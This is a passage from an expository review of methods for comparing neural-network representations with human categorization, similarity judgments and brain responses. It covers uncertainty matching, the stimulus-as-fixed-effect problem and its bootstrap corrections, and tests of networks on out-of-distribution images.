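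Peterson, Battleday and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers did not show human-like uncertainty. Some were too sure of their best guess or not sure enough, and others favoured different alternatives from people. The researchers then trained eight network designs on the distributions of human answers for 9,000 photographs and tested them on the other 1,000, repeating this with different splits so that every photograph was used in a test. These networks matched human uncertainty better than networks trained on a single correct label per photograph, and were much less confident when they were wrong. Methods that spread the probability over several labels without using human answers did not match people as well.

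The classifiers in that study date from 2019 or earlier, but the weak correlations with people's response times on fine triplets, described earlier, suggest that newer networks have a similar weakness.

A network's features can contain information about human uncertainty even if its stated confidence does not show it. Battleday and colleagues took the features of two classifiers and fitted psychological models to the CIFAR-10H answers. In a simple prototype model, the probability of choosing category *i* depends on the distance $d_i$ between the picture and the average member of that category:

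$$P(i)=\frac{e^{-\gamma d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma d_j}}$$

The parameter γ, which the researchers fitted to human answers, works like the temperature in the odd-one-out formula, except that a higher γ makes choices more decisive.

Models of this kind predicted people's choices well with features from the two classifiers, but not with older hand-designed features or features from a network trained without labels. *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) had earlier used the same approach on more than 300,000 human classifications, and its predictions came close to the reliability of that data. As with linear probing, the fitted models contain information about people that the networks did not learn.

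CIFAR-10H also tests a different kind of doubt from McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment. People hesitate over a tiny, blurred animal because they cannot see what it is, and a sharper photograph might remove the doubt. But they can be unsure whether bookends are furniture even when they know what bookends are. A network could match people's uncertainty about blurred pictures and still draw the boundary of "furniture" differently.

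### Which category pairs do people confuse?

Researchers can also use CIFAR-10H to measure how often people confuse each pair of categories. Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, compared these confusions with the distances between categories in eight trained networks. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.91. An untrained network with random weights reached 0.53, higher than one of the trained networks.

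The ten categories form only 45 pairs, and this set again has a strong contrast between broad groups, here animals and vehicles. Six categories are animals and four are vehicles, so 24 of the pairs (53%) combine an animal with a vehicle. The correlation with human similarity judgments for 3,400 pairs of THINGS concepts was only 0.11 for the untrained network, but 0.39 to 0.70 for seven of the eight trained networks.

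### How far does a new word extend?

Vera also compared networks and people on the boundaries of newly learned words, using experiments that Lewis and Frank published in 2018. In those experiments, 520 adults learned invented words, each from one or three example pictures, and then chose every picture the word could name from 24 others. They extended the word to other kinds of animal, vegetable or vehicle 1% of the time after seeing three examples of the same narrow type, such as three Dalmatians, and 77% of the time after seeing three examples of different kinds, such as three different animals.

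Vera gave the same pictures to the eight trained networks. A network accepted a new picture if the picture was at least as close to the centre of the examples as the least typical example. After varied examples, DINOv2-base and a classifier called ViT each accepted 10 of the 12 pictures that belonged to the broader category. ViT rejected a turtle and a railway car, while DINOv2-base rejected a potato and some broccoli. A score based on the number accepted would therefore be the same for both networks, even though they disagreed about four pictures.

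The turtle, the railway car and the potato are also the three pictures that people chose least often, in 62% to 72% of sessions. The two networks therefore disagreed mostly about pictures that people disagreed about too, but a sample of 12 is too small to establish a pattern.

The networks differed even more on pictures outside the category. DINOv2-base accepted 20 of 48 such pictures, and ViT accepted none. DINOv2-base accepted the turtle after both animal and vehicle examples, while ViT rejected it both times. People chose the turtle in 431 of 600 sessions after animal examples and in one session after vehicle examples. Vera designed this comparison after seeing the human results and describes it as exploratory. A different acceptance rule could change which pictures each network accepts.

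### When people disagree

If people disagree about whether bookends are furniture, a network that gives either answer is not necessarily wrong. This is a good reason not to score borderline items against a single correct label, but researchers can still test whether a network's probabilities match the split among people. If 60% of people count bookends as furniture, a network that assigns nearly all its probability to either answer misses something about the concept.

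Scoring a network by the share of individual answers it predicts rewards false certainty on borderline items. If 60% of people say yes to an item, a network that always answers yes will match 60% of their answers. A network that answers yes 60% of the time will match only 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), even though it reproduces the human distribution exactly. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because it is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the human shares.

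Estimating those shares requires many answers per item. With 51 answers, an estimate of a true share of 60% is typically off by about 7 percentage points. With the 30 students in McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment, the typical error is about 9 points. Researchers should not count differences of this size against a network, so they need a noise ceiling for distributions as well as for similarity scores.

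The same 60% can also arise in two ways. Perhaps 60% of people always count bookends as furniture and the rest never do, or everyone is unsure and says yes 60% of the time. If people were asked again, nobody would change their answer in the first case, and 48% would in the second. The textbook's figure of up to 22% for borderline items lies between these, which suggests that both lasting differences and personal uncertainty contribute, although some people may have remembered their first answer. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to ask the same people more than once, as McCloskey and Glucksberg did.

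## Can statistics carry a result beyond the stimuli that were tested?

Collecting more answers about bookends makes the result for bookends more precise. To draw a conclusion about furniture, a researcher also needs to know how much the result would change with other pieces of furniture. Statistical methods can estimate this from a single experiment, but only if the tested items resemble a random sample of the items the conclusion is about.

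### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

The psychologist Herbert Clark drew attention to this problem in 1973, in a critique of research on language. Suppose an experimenter shows people ten nouns and ten verbs and finds that they respond faster to the nouns. A standard test allows for differences between people, so it can show whether the result is likely to hold for other people. But it ignores differences between words, and these ten nouns may have been easy ones. Concluding from this test that people respond faster to nouns in general is a mistake, which Clark called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

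The name comes from a distinction in statistics. Researchers treat a factor, such as subjects or words, as a random effect if they regard the ones they tested as a random sample from a larger population. They treat it as a fixed effect if they are interested only in the ones they tested.

If *N* people each respond to the same *M* stimuli, the variance of the average response is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{subj}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{stim}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{res}}{NM}$$

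The first variance measures how much people differ from one another, and the second how much the stimuli differ. The third covers everything else, including measurement noise and one person's unusual reaction to one word. As *N* grows, the first and third terms approach zero, but the second stays the same. With invented variances of 4, 4 and 16, the terms are:

| People | Stimuli | Subject term | Stimulus term | Residual term | Total |
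|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0.680 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.008 | 0.428 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.400 | 0.001 | 0.403 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.248 |

Ten times as many stimuli reduce the total more than a hundred times as many people do.

The usual analysis averages each person's responses over the stimuli and then measures how much these averages vary between people. Because everyone saw the same stimuli, an unusually easy set shifts all the averages together, and the shift doesn't show up in the variation between people. The analysis therefore misses the stimulus term and underestimates the standard error (the square root of the variance), and adding people makes the underestimate worse. With 20 people and 10 stimuli, it gives a standard error of 0.53, when the true value is 0.82. With 2,000 people, it gives 0.05, about a twelfth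 of the true value of 0.63.

Researchers can avoid the problem by giving each person a different sample of *M* stimuli. The stimulus variance is then divided by *NM* instead of *M*, and the usual analysis is correct.

Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, say Clark's critique profoundly changed how researchers analysed experiments on language and memory. Many began to run two tests. F<sub>1</sub> compares the effect with the variation between subjects, and F<sub>2</sub> compares it with the variation between items. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, these tests produce false positives (significant results where no real effect exists) at ten or more times the intended rate.

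Clark had proposed combining the two values:

$$\min F'=\frac{F_1F_2}{F_1+F_2}$$

If F<sub>1</sub> is 8 and F<sub>2</sub> is 4, the combined value is 2.7. Forster and Dickinson found this test very conservative when items differ little, so it can miss real effects. Researchers can now instead use mixed models, which estimate variation between people and between stimuli together.

### Faces and the amygdala

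Brain-imaging researchers were slow to adopt these methods. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) examined 100 randomly selected experiments, 63 of which used several stimuli to represent a broader category. They knew of no brain-imaging experiment that had modelled both participants and stimuli as random effects.

One study built a model that gives each stimulus its own effect, and used it to reanalyse data from several experiments. In most of these datasets, the standard analysis had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200%. A statistic of 3 in the standard analysis would therefore fall to between 1 and 2.

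One dataset came from 111 people who had looked at 20 faces, half of them angry and half fearful, and at three simple shapes. Many earlier studies had found that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responds strongly to faces. The table gives *z*, the size of each effect divided by its uncertainty:

| Comparison in the amygdala | Standard analysis | Stimuli as a random effect |
|---|---|---|
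| Faces against shapes | 26 | 2.8 |
| Angry against fearful faces | 3.3 | 0.7 |

The estimated responses hardly changed, but the estimates became much less certain. Part of the drop in *z* may come from the new model itself, which lowered *z* by about 18% in simulations with only 16 stimuli and no real differences between them. The reductions in the amygdala were much larger, at 89% and 78%.

In the fusiform face area, a region known for responding to faces, the difference between faces and shapes had a *z* of 31 in the standard analysis but was not significant in the new one. Westfall and colleagues attribute this to how strongly the region's response varied from one face to another. If individual faces produce very different responses, 20 of them give an imprecise estimate of the response to faces in general.

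Another experiment shows that the reduction depends on the number of stimuli. Participants solved arithmetic problems drawn from a pool of more than 7,000 and listened to stories, and nearly all of them heard the same six stories. Treating stimuli as a random effect reduced the average *z* by 4% for the arithmetic problems and by 45% for the stories.

These experiments measured the strength of brain activity rather than its geometry, but a comparison of dissimilarity matrices also depends on which stimuli the researchers chose.

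### Why pairs are not separate observations

RSA adds a complication because its data come from pairs of stimuli. The standard set of 92 photographs gives 4,186 pairs, but these aren't independent samples because each photograph appears in 91 of them. If one photograph of a dog is unusually dark, it can change the values for all 91 of its pairs.

A simplified model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each dissimilarity is $u_i+u_j+e_{ij}$, where $u_i$ reflects how unusual stimulus *i* is and $e_{ij}$ is specific to the pair. If each *u* has a variance of 1 and each *e* a variance of 2, a single entry has a variance of 4. Treating the 4,186 entries as independent would give their average a variance of 4/4,186, or about 0.001. The correct value is

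$$\frac{4}{92}+\frac{2}{4186}\approx 0.044$$

which is 46 times larger. The first term falls only when the number of stimuli rises. This calculation concerns the average dissimilarity, but the same dependence affects a correlation between matrices, because pairs with a stimulus in common also contribute to the correlation together.

Schütt and colleagues list this dependence among the main obstacles to drawing conclusions about new stimuli from RSA. Researchers cannot calculate a separate score for each stimulus and measure how much the scores vary, as they can for subjects. They can use the bootstrap instead, which treats the tested stimuli as a stand-in for the population and draws new sets from them:

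1. Draw *M* stimuli at random from the original *M*, putting each one back after drawing it. Some stimuli will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Build the network's matrix and the human matrix for this new set.
3. Leave out any entry that compares a stimulus with itself.
4. Calculate the similarity score.
5. Repeat these steps many times. The variance of the scores estimates how much the score would change with new stimuli from the same population.

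The third step matters because a stimulus has a dissimilarity of zero to itself in every system, so including such entries would raise every model's score. For example, suppose the draw from the four-item set at the start of this report contains the dog twice and the car and the bus once each. The correlation between the network and the person is 0.92 without the dog–dog entry and 0.95 with it.

### Noise counted three times

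Researchers usually want their conclusions to hold for new people as well as new stimuli. The obvious method is a two-factor bootstrap, which resamples both at once, but Schütt and colleagues show that it overestimates the uncertainty.

If an experimenter repeated the whole study with new people and new stimuli, the variance of the score would have three parts:

$$\sigma^2_{both}\approx\sigma^2_{subj}+\sigma^2_{stim}+\sigma^2_{noise}$$

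The noise term includes measurement noise and differences in how particular people respond to particular stimuli. When researchers resample only subjects, each subject's data bring their noise with them, so the result estimates the subject variance plus the noise variance. Likewise, resampling only stimuli estimates the stimulus variance plus the noise variance. Resampling both brings in the noise through the subjects, through the stimuli, and once more through their combinations:

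$$\hat\sigma^2_{both}\approx\sigma^2_{subj}+\sigma^2_{stim}+3\sigma^2_{noise}$$

To remove the two extra copies of the noise, Schütt and colleagues run all three bootstraps and combine them:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{corrected}=2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{subj}+\hat\sigma^2_{stim}\right)-\hat\sigma^2_{both}$$

The part in brackets contains the noise twice, so doubling it gives two copies of the subject variance, two of the stimulus variance and four of the noise. Subtracting the two-factor result leaves one copy of each.

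Suppose the true variances are 1 for subjects, 4 for stimuli and 2 for noise, so the correct total is 7. The bootstrap over subjects gives 1 + 2 = 3, the bootstrap over stimuli gives 4 + 2 = 6, and the two-factor bootstrap gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11. The corrected value is 2(3 + 6) − 11 = 7.

The choice of method can decide whether a result is significant. Suppose these are variances of the difference between two models' scores, and the observed difference is 6 in the same units. With 20 subjects and at least as many stimuli, a *t*-test at the 5% level requires the difference to be about 2.1 times its standard error.

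| Bootstrap | Variance | Standard error | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects only | 3 | 1.73 | 3.5 |
| Stimuli only | 6 | 2.45 | 2.4 |
| Both, uncorrected | 11 | 3.32 | 1.8 |
| Both, corrected | 7 | 2.65 | 2.3 |

Resampling only subjects makes the difference look much more certain than it is, while the uncorrected method hides it.

The simple correction is approximate, because a bootstrap over *n* items underestimates their variance by a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n*. With 20 subjects and 40 stimuli, the correction would give an average of 6.85 instead of 7. Schütt and colleagues also provide an exact formula that removes this error. Because each bootstrap estimate varies by chance, the combined estimate could be negative. They prevent this by keeping it between the larger one-factor estimate and the uncorrected two-factor estimate.

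### Testing the methods on simulated data

Schütt and colleagues checked these methods on data for which they knew the right answer. In one simulation, they created two models that performed equally well on a pool of 1,000 stimuli, then drew a smaller set from the pool for each simulated experiment. Any significant difference between the models was therefore a false positive. When tests treated only subjects as random, the false positive rate rose with the number of subjects, reaching 60% at 40 subjects. On any small set of stimuli, one of the models will happen to do better, and adding subjects makes that accidental advantage look more certain. Tests that also resampled the stimuli kept the rate below the intended 5%.

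A second set of simulations was closer to real experiments. Schütt and colleagues used one layer of AlexNet to generate simulated brain scans, then tested whether the analysis could identify that layer among the others. Each experiment used a random set of photographs, and each simulated subject had a different random set of measuring points. The corrected bootstrap estimated the uncertainty accurately when there were at least about 20 subjects and 40 stimuli. A wrong layer scored significantly higher than the true one in only 0.3% of the simulations, although this rate would rise if the competing models were more alike.

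With fewer than about 40 stimuli, the bootstrap over stimuli overestimated the uncertainty, so real differences were harder to detect. But with very few subjects, the bootstrap over subjects underestimated it, which makes false positives more likely. The software that Schütt and colleagues released corrects for this underestimate.

They also drew smaller samples from real recordings of mouse visual cortex, and the corrected bootstrap again gave accurate estimates with 40 or more stimuli. Forty stimuli are enough to estimate how uncertain a comparison between two models is, but the uncertainty may still be too large to distinguish the models.

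In the AlexNet simulations, scores varied more between sets of stimuli than between groups of subjects, so adding stimuli helped more than adding subjects. Schütt and colleagues expect adding subjects to help more when people differ more than stimuli do.

### Models fitted to human data

A network fitted to human data, as in linear probing, can score well because it has adapted to the particular people and stimuli in that data, so researchers have to test it on new people and new stimuli. In the study by Peterson and colleagues, for example, the fitted weights worked less well on new pictures than on new pairs of familiar pictures.

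Schütt and colleagues use two-factor cross-validation. They divide both the people and the stimuli into groups, called folds, and hold out a fold of each. They fit the model to the remaining people's data on the remaining stimuli, then score it on the held-out people's data for the held-out stimuli. They repeat this with different folds held out and average the results.

This procedure leaves out most pairs. With 40 stimuli in five folds, each test uses eight stimuli, which form 28 pairs. The five tests together use 140 of the 780 pairs in the full matrix, or 18%. No test includes the other pairs, because they combine stimuli from different folds. The score therefore depends partly on how the stimuli happened to be divided into folds.

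To remove this extra variation, Schütt and colleagues randomly divide the stimuli into folds in two different ways for each bootstrap sample. Let $V_1$ be the variance of the scores with one division and $V_2$ the variance when each score is the average of two. Averaging halves the variance that comes from the divisions, so the variance without it is $2V_2-V_1$. For example, if the divisions add 2 to a variance of 7, $V_1$ is 9 and $V_2$ is 8, and the formula gives 7.

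Fitting a network thousands of times may take too long if it has many adjustable weights. Researchers can instead fit it once, on separate data, but their conclusions then apply only to the network as fitted to those data.

### What researchers hold fixed

Many experiments have too few people or stimuli to treat both as random. In their example with real data, Nili and colleagues had scans of human IT cortex from only four people. They judged this too few to treat subjects as a random effect, so they resampled the stimuli and held the participants fixed. Their error bars estimate how the scores would change if the same four people saw other images. Studies of two macaques have the same limitation, and Schütt and colleagues point out that it may rule out conclusions about other animals.

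Comparisons with the average THINGS judgments also treat the participants as fixed. The embedding combines everyone's choices into one set of similarities, so a researcher who has only the embedding can resample the objects but not the people. With so many participants, the average would probably be similar in another sample from the same population.

Other studies instead calculate a score for each participant and test whether the average differs between two models. Schütt and colleagues consider this test valid for new people, but only if they see exactly the same stimuli. They add that researchers who predict brain activity directly, rather than comparing matrices, often estimate the uncertainty of their scores only from the test data, or not at all.

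How to interpret a score also depends on what it is compared with. Schütt and colleagues describe a test against zero as a low bar, because physically very similar images tend to be similar in any representation. A network can therefore score reliably above zero, on new stimuli and with new people, without representing the images much as people do. Comparing its score with those of other models and with the noise ceiling is more informative.

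### Which population?

The bootstrap over stimuli supports conclusions only about the population from which the tested stimuli could be a random sample. Some experiments don't need to generalize to a larger population, such as Schütt and colleagues' example of a study of finger movements that tested all five fingers. Researchers who use photographs or words nearly always want to draw conclusions about items they did not test.

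Westfall and colleagues use a broad definition, in which stimuli count as random if others could have served the experimenter's purposes just as well, even if the experimenter chose them with great care. It is reasonable to treat such stimuli as random, since an experimenter who wanted a picture of a dog would usually have accepted another one. But the definition does not specify what the other stimuli would have been, and the score depends on which ones are considered.

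About half of the 92 photographs are animate. If a researcher resamples them, about 95% of the new sets will contain between 37 and 55 animate images, and about half of the pairs will still combine an animate image with an inanimate one, so the broad contrast will be about as strong as in the original set. A network that shared only this contrast with people, with a gap of twice the noise, would keep scoring around 0.50. The bootstrap would correctly show that the score is stable across sets of this kind, but not that it would fall to about zero on a set containing only animals.

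The researchers who assembled the set chose to make half of its images animate, a balance that no natural population of images has. If the set had the smaller share of animate objects found in THINGS, the same two systems would score lower. Each score would be correct for its own population of images.

A published sampling procedure makes it clearer which population the stimuli came from. In their simulations, Schütt and colleagues picked a category at random from ecoset, a collection of photographs in 565 categories, and then picked a photograph at random from that category. In the resulting population, every category is equally likely, even if people see some categories more often than others. THINGS was also built by a set procedure, but its 1,854 objects are nearly all of those that passed the selection rules, rather than a small sample of them.

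Researchers also have to decide whether to resample photographs or objects. The experiment with snakes and ropes used 64 photographs but only 16 objects. More photographs of the same snake would reduce the uncertainty about that snake, but not about animals in general. Resampling the 64 photographs as if they were unrelated would understate this broader uncertainty, just as ignoring stimuli leaves out the stimulus term in Clark's case.

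### When the variation is systematic

Tal Yarkoni takes the argument further in *The generalizability crisis*. He points out that psychologists routinely treat subjects as random but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly intend their conclusions to apply to other stimuli, tasks and sites. He argues that this can greatly increase false positives and often leads to broad claims that the data do not support. The task is an obvious example for similarity scores. The language models described earlier matched people much better when rating words than when listing properties, and resampling the words would not have revealed that difference.

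Adding more random effects does not fully solve the problem. A random effect treats the differences between stimuli as chance variation around an average, but many of these differences have a cause. Suppose a network scores 0.7 on sets that mix several categories and 0.1 on sets drawn from a single one. An analysis of an equal number of each would estimate an average of 0.4, with wide uncertainty. That average describes neither kind of set, and it would be more useful to know why they differ. If the researcher had tested only mixed sets, the analysis would not reveal the difference. The same problem applies to the two systems that Dujmović and colleagues compared. Their similarity on birds and bicycles would have stayed high however many times those images were resampled, but it disappeared on dogs and airplanes.

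Modelling stimuli individually can still help researchers find such causes. When Westfall and colleagues looked at the estimated amygdala response to each face, they noticed that Black faces seemed to produce larger responses than white ones. They added race to the model as a fixed effect and found weak support for this difference, with a *z* of 1.55. They acknowledge that the test was circular, because the same data had suggested the hypothesis, and recommend testing it on independent data. A researcher who found that a network's errors came mostly from one kind of image could follow the same procedure.

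In a commentary on Yarkoni's paper, Braver and Braver (2022) share his concern but not his pessimism. They recommend incremental improvements and meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. A meta-analysis of similarity scores could compare stimulus sets and examine which of their properties predict a higher score. This would work only if the studies used different stimuli. Combining the more than 35 papers based on the same set of photographs would add people, brain recordings and models, but the stimulus term would stay as large as in a single study. Even a varied collection of studies covers only the kinds of stimuli researchers have already tried. Comparing a network with people on other kinds, such as sketches or distorted photographs, requires new experiments.

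## Do the scores survive on unfamiliar kinds of images?

Researchers can test a score on new images of the same kind, such as more photographs of dogs for a network already scored on dogs. They can also test it on new categories, such as furniture for a model fitted to animals, or on a new kind of image, such as line drawings, visual noise or computer-generated shapes. Resampling the original images estimates only how much the score would vary with new images of the same kind.

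A result can hold up in one of these tests and fail in another. For example, the weights that Peterson and colleagues fitted to animals worked fairly well on new animal pictures but badly on furniture. Stimuli are out-of-distribution if the set used to train, fit or previously score a model contained nothing of their kind.

### Artificial objects

An early test with a new kind of image came from Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks and the human brain*. They compared brain scans with 14 networks that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The scans came from three experiments:

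| Experiment | People | Images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Eight kinds of real object, in the original and with brightness, contrast and spatial frequency equalised |
| 2 | 10 | Six kinds of real object, in the original, with only fine detail and with only coarse detail |
| 3 | 6 | Eight kinds of real object and nine kinds of computer-generated shape |

The eight kinds of real object were bodies, cats, elephants, faces, cars, chairs, houses and scissors. The researchers averaged the responses to ten images of each kind, so a matrix for the real objects had 28 pairs and one for the artificial shapes had 36. They built matrices for four lower visual areas, V1 to V4, and two higher regions, LOT and VOT, which correspond roughly to IT cortex in monkeys.

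To allow for noise, they calculated the share of the explainable variance that each network layer captured:

$$\text{share}=\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the network's matrix and the brain's, and *c* is the lower bound of the noise ceiling. A network counted as fully capturing a region if its best layer's share was not significantly below 1.

| Images | Lower visual areas | LOT and VOT |
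|---|---|---|
| Real objects, original | Fully captured by some networks | Fully captured by none; about 60% at best |
| Real objects, filtered or equalised | Fully captured by some networks | Fully captured by none |
| Artificial shapes | Fully captured by none | Fully captured by one network |

The match in the lower areas therefore persisted despite large changes to the pictures, as long as they still showed real objects. With artificial shapes, the share fell significantly in V1 and V2 for several networks, including GoogLeNet and VGG-16. AlexNet's share also fell, but the drop was not quite statistically significant.

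The clearest drops were in V1 and V2, which is surprising because these areas respond to simple features such as edges, which every image has. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam suggest that real objects differ in obvious ways, such as the round outline of a face, which both the lower areas and the networks pick up. The artificial shapes have similar textures and pieces of contour, and differ mainly in how the pieces join. The networks may detect the pieces without registering how they fit together. The higher brain regions grouped the shapes by both local details and overall form, while the networks seemed to rely mostly on local details. Training one network on pictures with altered textures, which makes it rely more on shape to recognise objects, did not make its matrices more like the brain's.

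The artificial shapes also lack the division between animate and inanimate objects that the real objects have. Four of the eight kinds of real object are animate, so 16 of the 28 pairs combine an animate kind with an inanimate one. The higher brain regions and the networks both separated the two groups, but faces and bodies, which are both animate, were far apart in the brain and close together in the networks. The loss of the animate/inanimate division is unlikely to explain the main result, because the clearest drops were not in the higher regions.

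Noisier brain data for the artificial shapes would not explain the drops either, because noise tends to raise a network's measured share. With six people, the lower bound of the ceiling compares each person's matrix with the average of the other five. If everyone shares the same underlying pattern, the reliability of one person's matrix cancels out of the formula, and the expected share is the true share divided by the reliability of that average. For example, if a network's true share is 0.49 and one person's matrix has a reliability of 0.8, the average of five has a reliability of 0.95 and the formula gives 0.51. If one person's reliability is only 0.5, the average has a reliability of 0.83 and the formula gives 0.59.

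The successes are less certain than the failures, because with only six people, a network could score well below 1 without the difference being statistically significant. Some of the networks that "fully captured" the lower areas may not have.

### From natural scenes to gratings

Later researchers tested networks on a wider range of unfamiliar images. The Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) contains brain scans of eight people who together saw more than 70,000 photographs of natural scenes. In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2025) scanned the same people as they viewed 284 new images, a set called NSD-synthetic. It has 112 spiral gratings, 64 patterns of coloured noise and 40 single words. The remaining 68 are other kinds of noise, a few natural scenes, and pictures with altered contrast or structure.

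The researchers first checked that the scans were reliable. In and around the visual cortex, the image accounted for about 36–80% of the variance in the response to a single presentation. The signal was strongest in the early visual areas and weaker in higher ones, probably because gratings and noise contain little that higher areas respond to.

They also checked that the brain itself responded differently to the new images. In a two-dimensional plot, responses to the synthetic images formed a separate cluster, with those to the few natural scenes closest to the NSD responses. Responses from two ordinary NSD sessions overlapped, so a change of session does not explain the separation.

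Gifford and colleagues then fitted a linear regression to NSD responses to predict the activity at each point in the visual cortex from AlexNet's features. Unlike RSA, this method predicts the brain's responses directly. They tested the model on the synthetic images and on NSD photographs left out of the fitting. It explained a smaller share of the explainable variance for the synthetic images than for the photographs, in both lower and higher visual areas.

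They divided each result by its noise ceiling and compared the two sets only at points where both ceilings exceeded 0.3, so a lack of signal does not account for the drop. But the synthetic images produced weaker signals in the higher areas, so this rule probably excluded more points there, and the comparison is fairest for the early areas.

On the synthetic images, networks trained without labels predicted the responses better than networks trained on a labelled task. This difference did not appear on NSD photographs, even though nobody had designed the synthetic images to bring out differences between these networks. The version of the study published in 2026 adds that predictions got worse the further the test data were from the training data.

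The size of the drop depends on the mix of images. Gratings and coloured noise make up 62% of NSD-synthetic, so they affect the overall result more than words or altered scenes do. The set also has its own broad contrasts, such as words versus gratings, which could account for some of the variance that a model explains.

### Missing features or unsuitable weights?

A fitted model can fail on new images even if the network has the right features. Suppose a point in the brain responds only to feature $x_1$, and a network has both $x_1$ and another feature, $x_2$. If the two features always have the same value in natural scenes, the regression cannot tell which one matters, and may give each a weight of one half. Its predictions for natural scenes will be perfect. If the features vary independently, and equally, in a new set of images, the prediction is

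$$\hat y=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$$

and it explains only half of the variance in the response. Fitting the weights again on the new images would restore a perfect prediction.

Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, did refit the weights, using about 170 of the NSD-synthetic images, and tested the networks on about 57 others. Their results therefore show how useful a network's features are for synthetic images, while Gifford and colleagues tested whether weights learned from natural scenes still work.

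Nakamura and colleagues also used a different score. A brain region's response to an image is a pattern across many measuring points. The researchers identified the patterns that recurred when a person saw the same images again, then asked how much of each one lay within the range of patterns that a network's predictions could form. If a unit vector $u$ describes a recurring pattern and the columns of $Q$ describe that range, the coverage is

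$$\lVert Q^{\top}u\rVert^2$$

Coverage is 1 if the pattern lies entirely within the range, 0.75 if it is at 30 degrees to the range, and 0 if it is at right angles. As a benchmark, the researchers also predicted each person's responses from the brains of the other people. They then compared each network's average coverage with the typical result from another human brain.

On natural photographs, four trained networks had an average coverage of 0.75, compared with 0.57 for copies with random weights. On the synthetic images, the trained networks kept high scores relative to human brains, but so did an untrained vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches. On natural photographs, this transformer had the lowest coverage of the four untrained designs, at 0.51. A high score on synthetic images therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything from photographs.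 The network's basic design may be enough to represent simple patterns usefully.

This study does not contradict the drop that Gifford and colleagues found, because features can remain useful after refitting even if the old weights fail. Nakamura and colleagues describe their test as a check on a shift between datasets, because the two sets also differed in how the researchers selected the images and processed the brain data. They examined only V1 to V4, so the result does not extend to the higher regions that matter most for object categories.

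Prediction accuracy can also miss differences between networks on familiar images. In the tests with natural photographs, a trained network and its untrained copy had accuracies within 0.01 of each other in 29 comparisons. In 21 of these, the trained network's coverage was higher by more than 0.035. Only a tenth of equally accurate pairs of human brains differed by more than that. Two models that predict responses about equally well may therefore capture different parts of them.

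### When a category is missing

Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, tested what happens when a whole category is missing from the images used for fitting. Their method scores each image by how closely a group of networks agrees about it:

1. Record every network's activations for the same large set of images.
2. Rotate each network's cloud of points to match the average of all the clouds as closely as possible.
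3. Recalculate the average and repeat until it settles.
4. Apply the final rotations to new images. For each image, average the cosine similarity between every pair of networks.

The score for image *j*, with *N* networks, is

$$S_j=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{p\neq q}\cos(y_{pj},y_{qj})$$

where $y_{pj}$ is network *p*'s rotated response to the image. No human data enter this calculation. A high score means that the networks agree with one another.

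For their main tests, Saha and colleagues fitted the rotations to 45,000 ImageNet photographs and scored 5,000 others. The scores were similar for very different groups of networks, so an image with low agreement in one family of networks tended to have low agreement in others. Agreement was highest for images that were typical of their category.

The scores for a category such as birds hardly changed when the researchers fitted the rotations to images of that category alone. When they left the category out of the fitting, its scores were largely uncorrelated with the usual ones. They conclude that the method does not generalise reliably to stimuli very different from those used in the fitting.

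The networks were the same in both cases and only the rotations differed, so this failure does not show that the networks disagree about birds. The features that distinguish one bird from another may hardly vary among pictures of furniture and vehicles, so fitting the rotations to those pictures would give little information about how to line up two networks' bird features. The result is still a reason not to use a shared space built from some categories to measure agreement about others.

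Agreement among networks also poorly predicts agreement among people. Saha and colleagues applied the same method to the brains of four people who had seen the same 1,000 NSD photographs, treating each region of each brain as a separate network. How much the brains agreed on an image had little relation to how much the networks agreed on it, even for higher visual regions. The networks' scores for THINGS photographs also had no significant relation to how easily people remembered, named or recognised the photographs.

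The comparison with brains is less conclusive because of noise. In the higher regions, the aligned responses of different brains correlated at only 0.15 to 0.17, without correction for noise. Scores from neighbouring regions agreed, which suggests that they contain a real signal. But as Gifford and colleagues note, regions scanned in the same person can share noise, which could produce some of this agreement. A noise ceiling for each image's score would show the strongest match with networks that the data could reveal.

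### Convergence and the number of test images

Saha and colleagues used the same method to examine the platonic hypothesis. They used 800 photographs and their captions to align networks trained only on images with language models trained only on text, then tested the alignment on 200 new pairs. The method picked the right photograph for a caption 54% of the time and the right caption for a photograph 41.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. CLIP, which was trained on matched images and text, scored 52.5% and 58%, respectively.

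These results support the claim that separately trained networks share some structure, but a test with 200 pairs cannot show how fine that structure is. Suppose that images and captions agree only about which of *G* equally common groups a scene belongs to, such as surfing or cooking, and that any choice within a group is a guess. With *n* test pairs, the expected accuracy is

$$\frac{G}{n}\left[1-\left(1-\frac1G\right)^n\right]$$

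| Groups | 200 pairs | 2,000 pairs | 20,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 150 | 55% | 7.5% | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 43% | 5% |

About 150 groups would therefore be enough to match the 54% result, even if the networks shared no finer distinctions. With only 200 pairs, few other scenes come from the same group as the correct one, but with 20,000 many do, so picking the right one requires much more detail.

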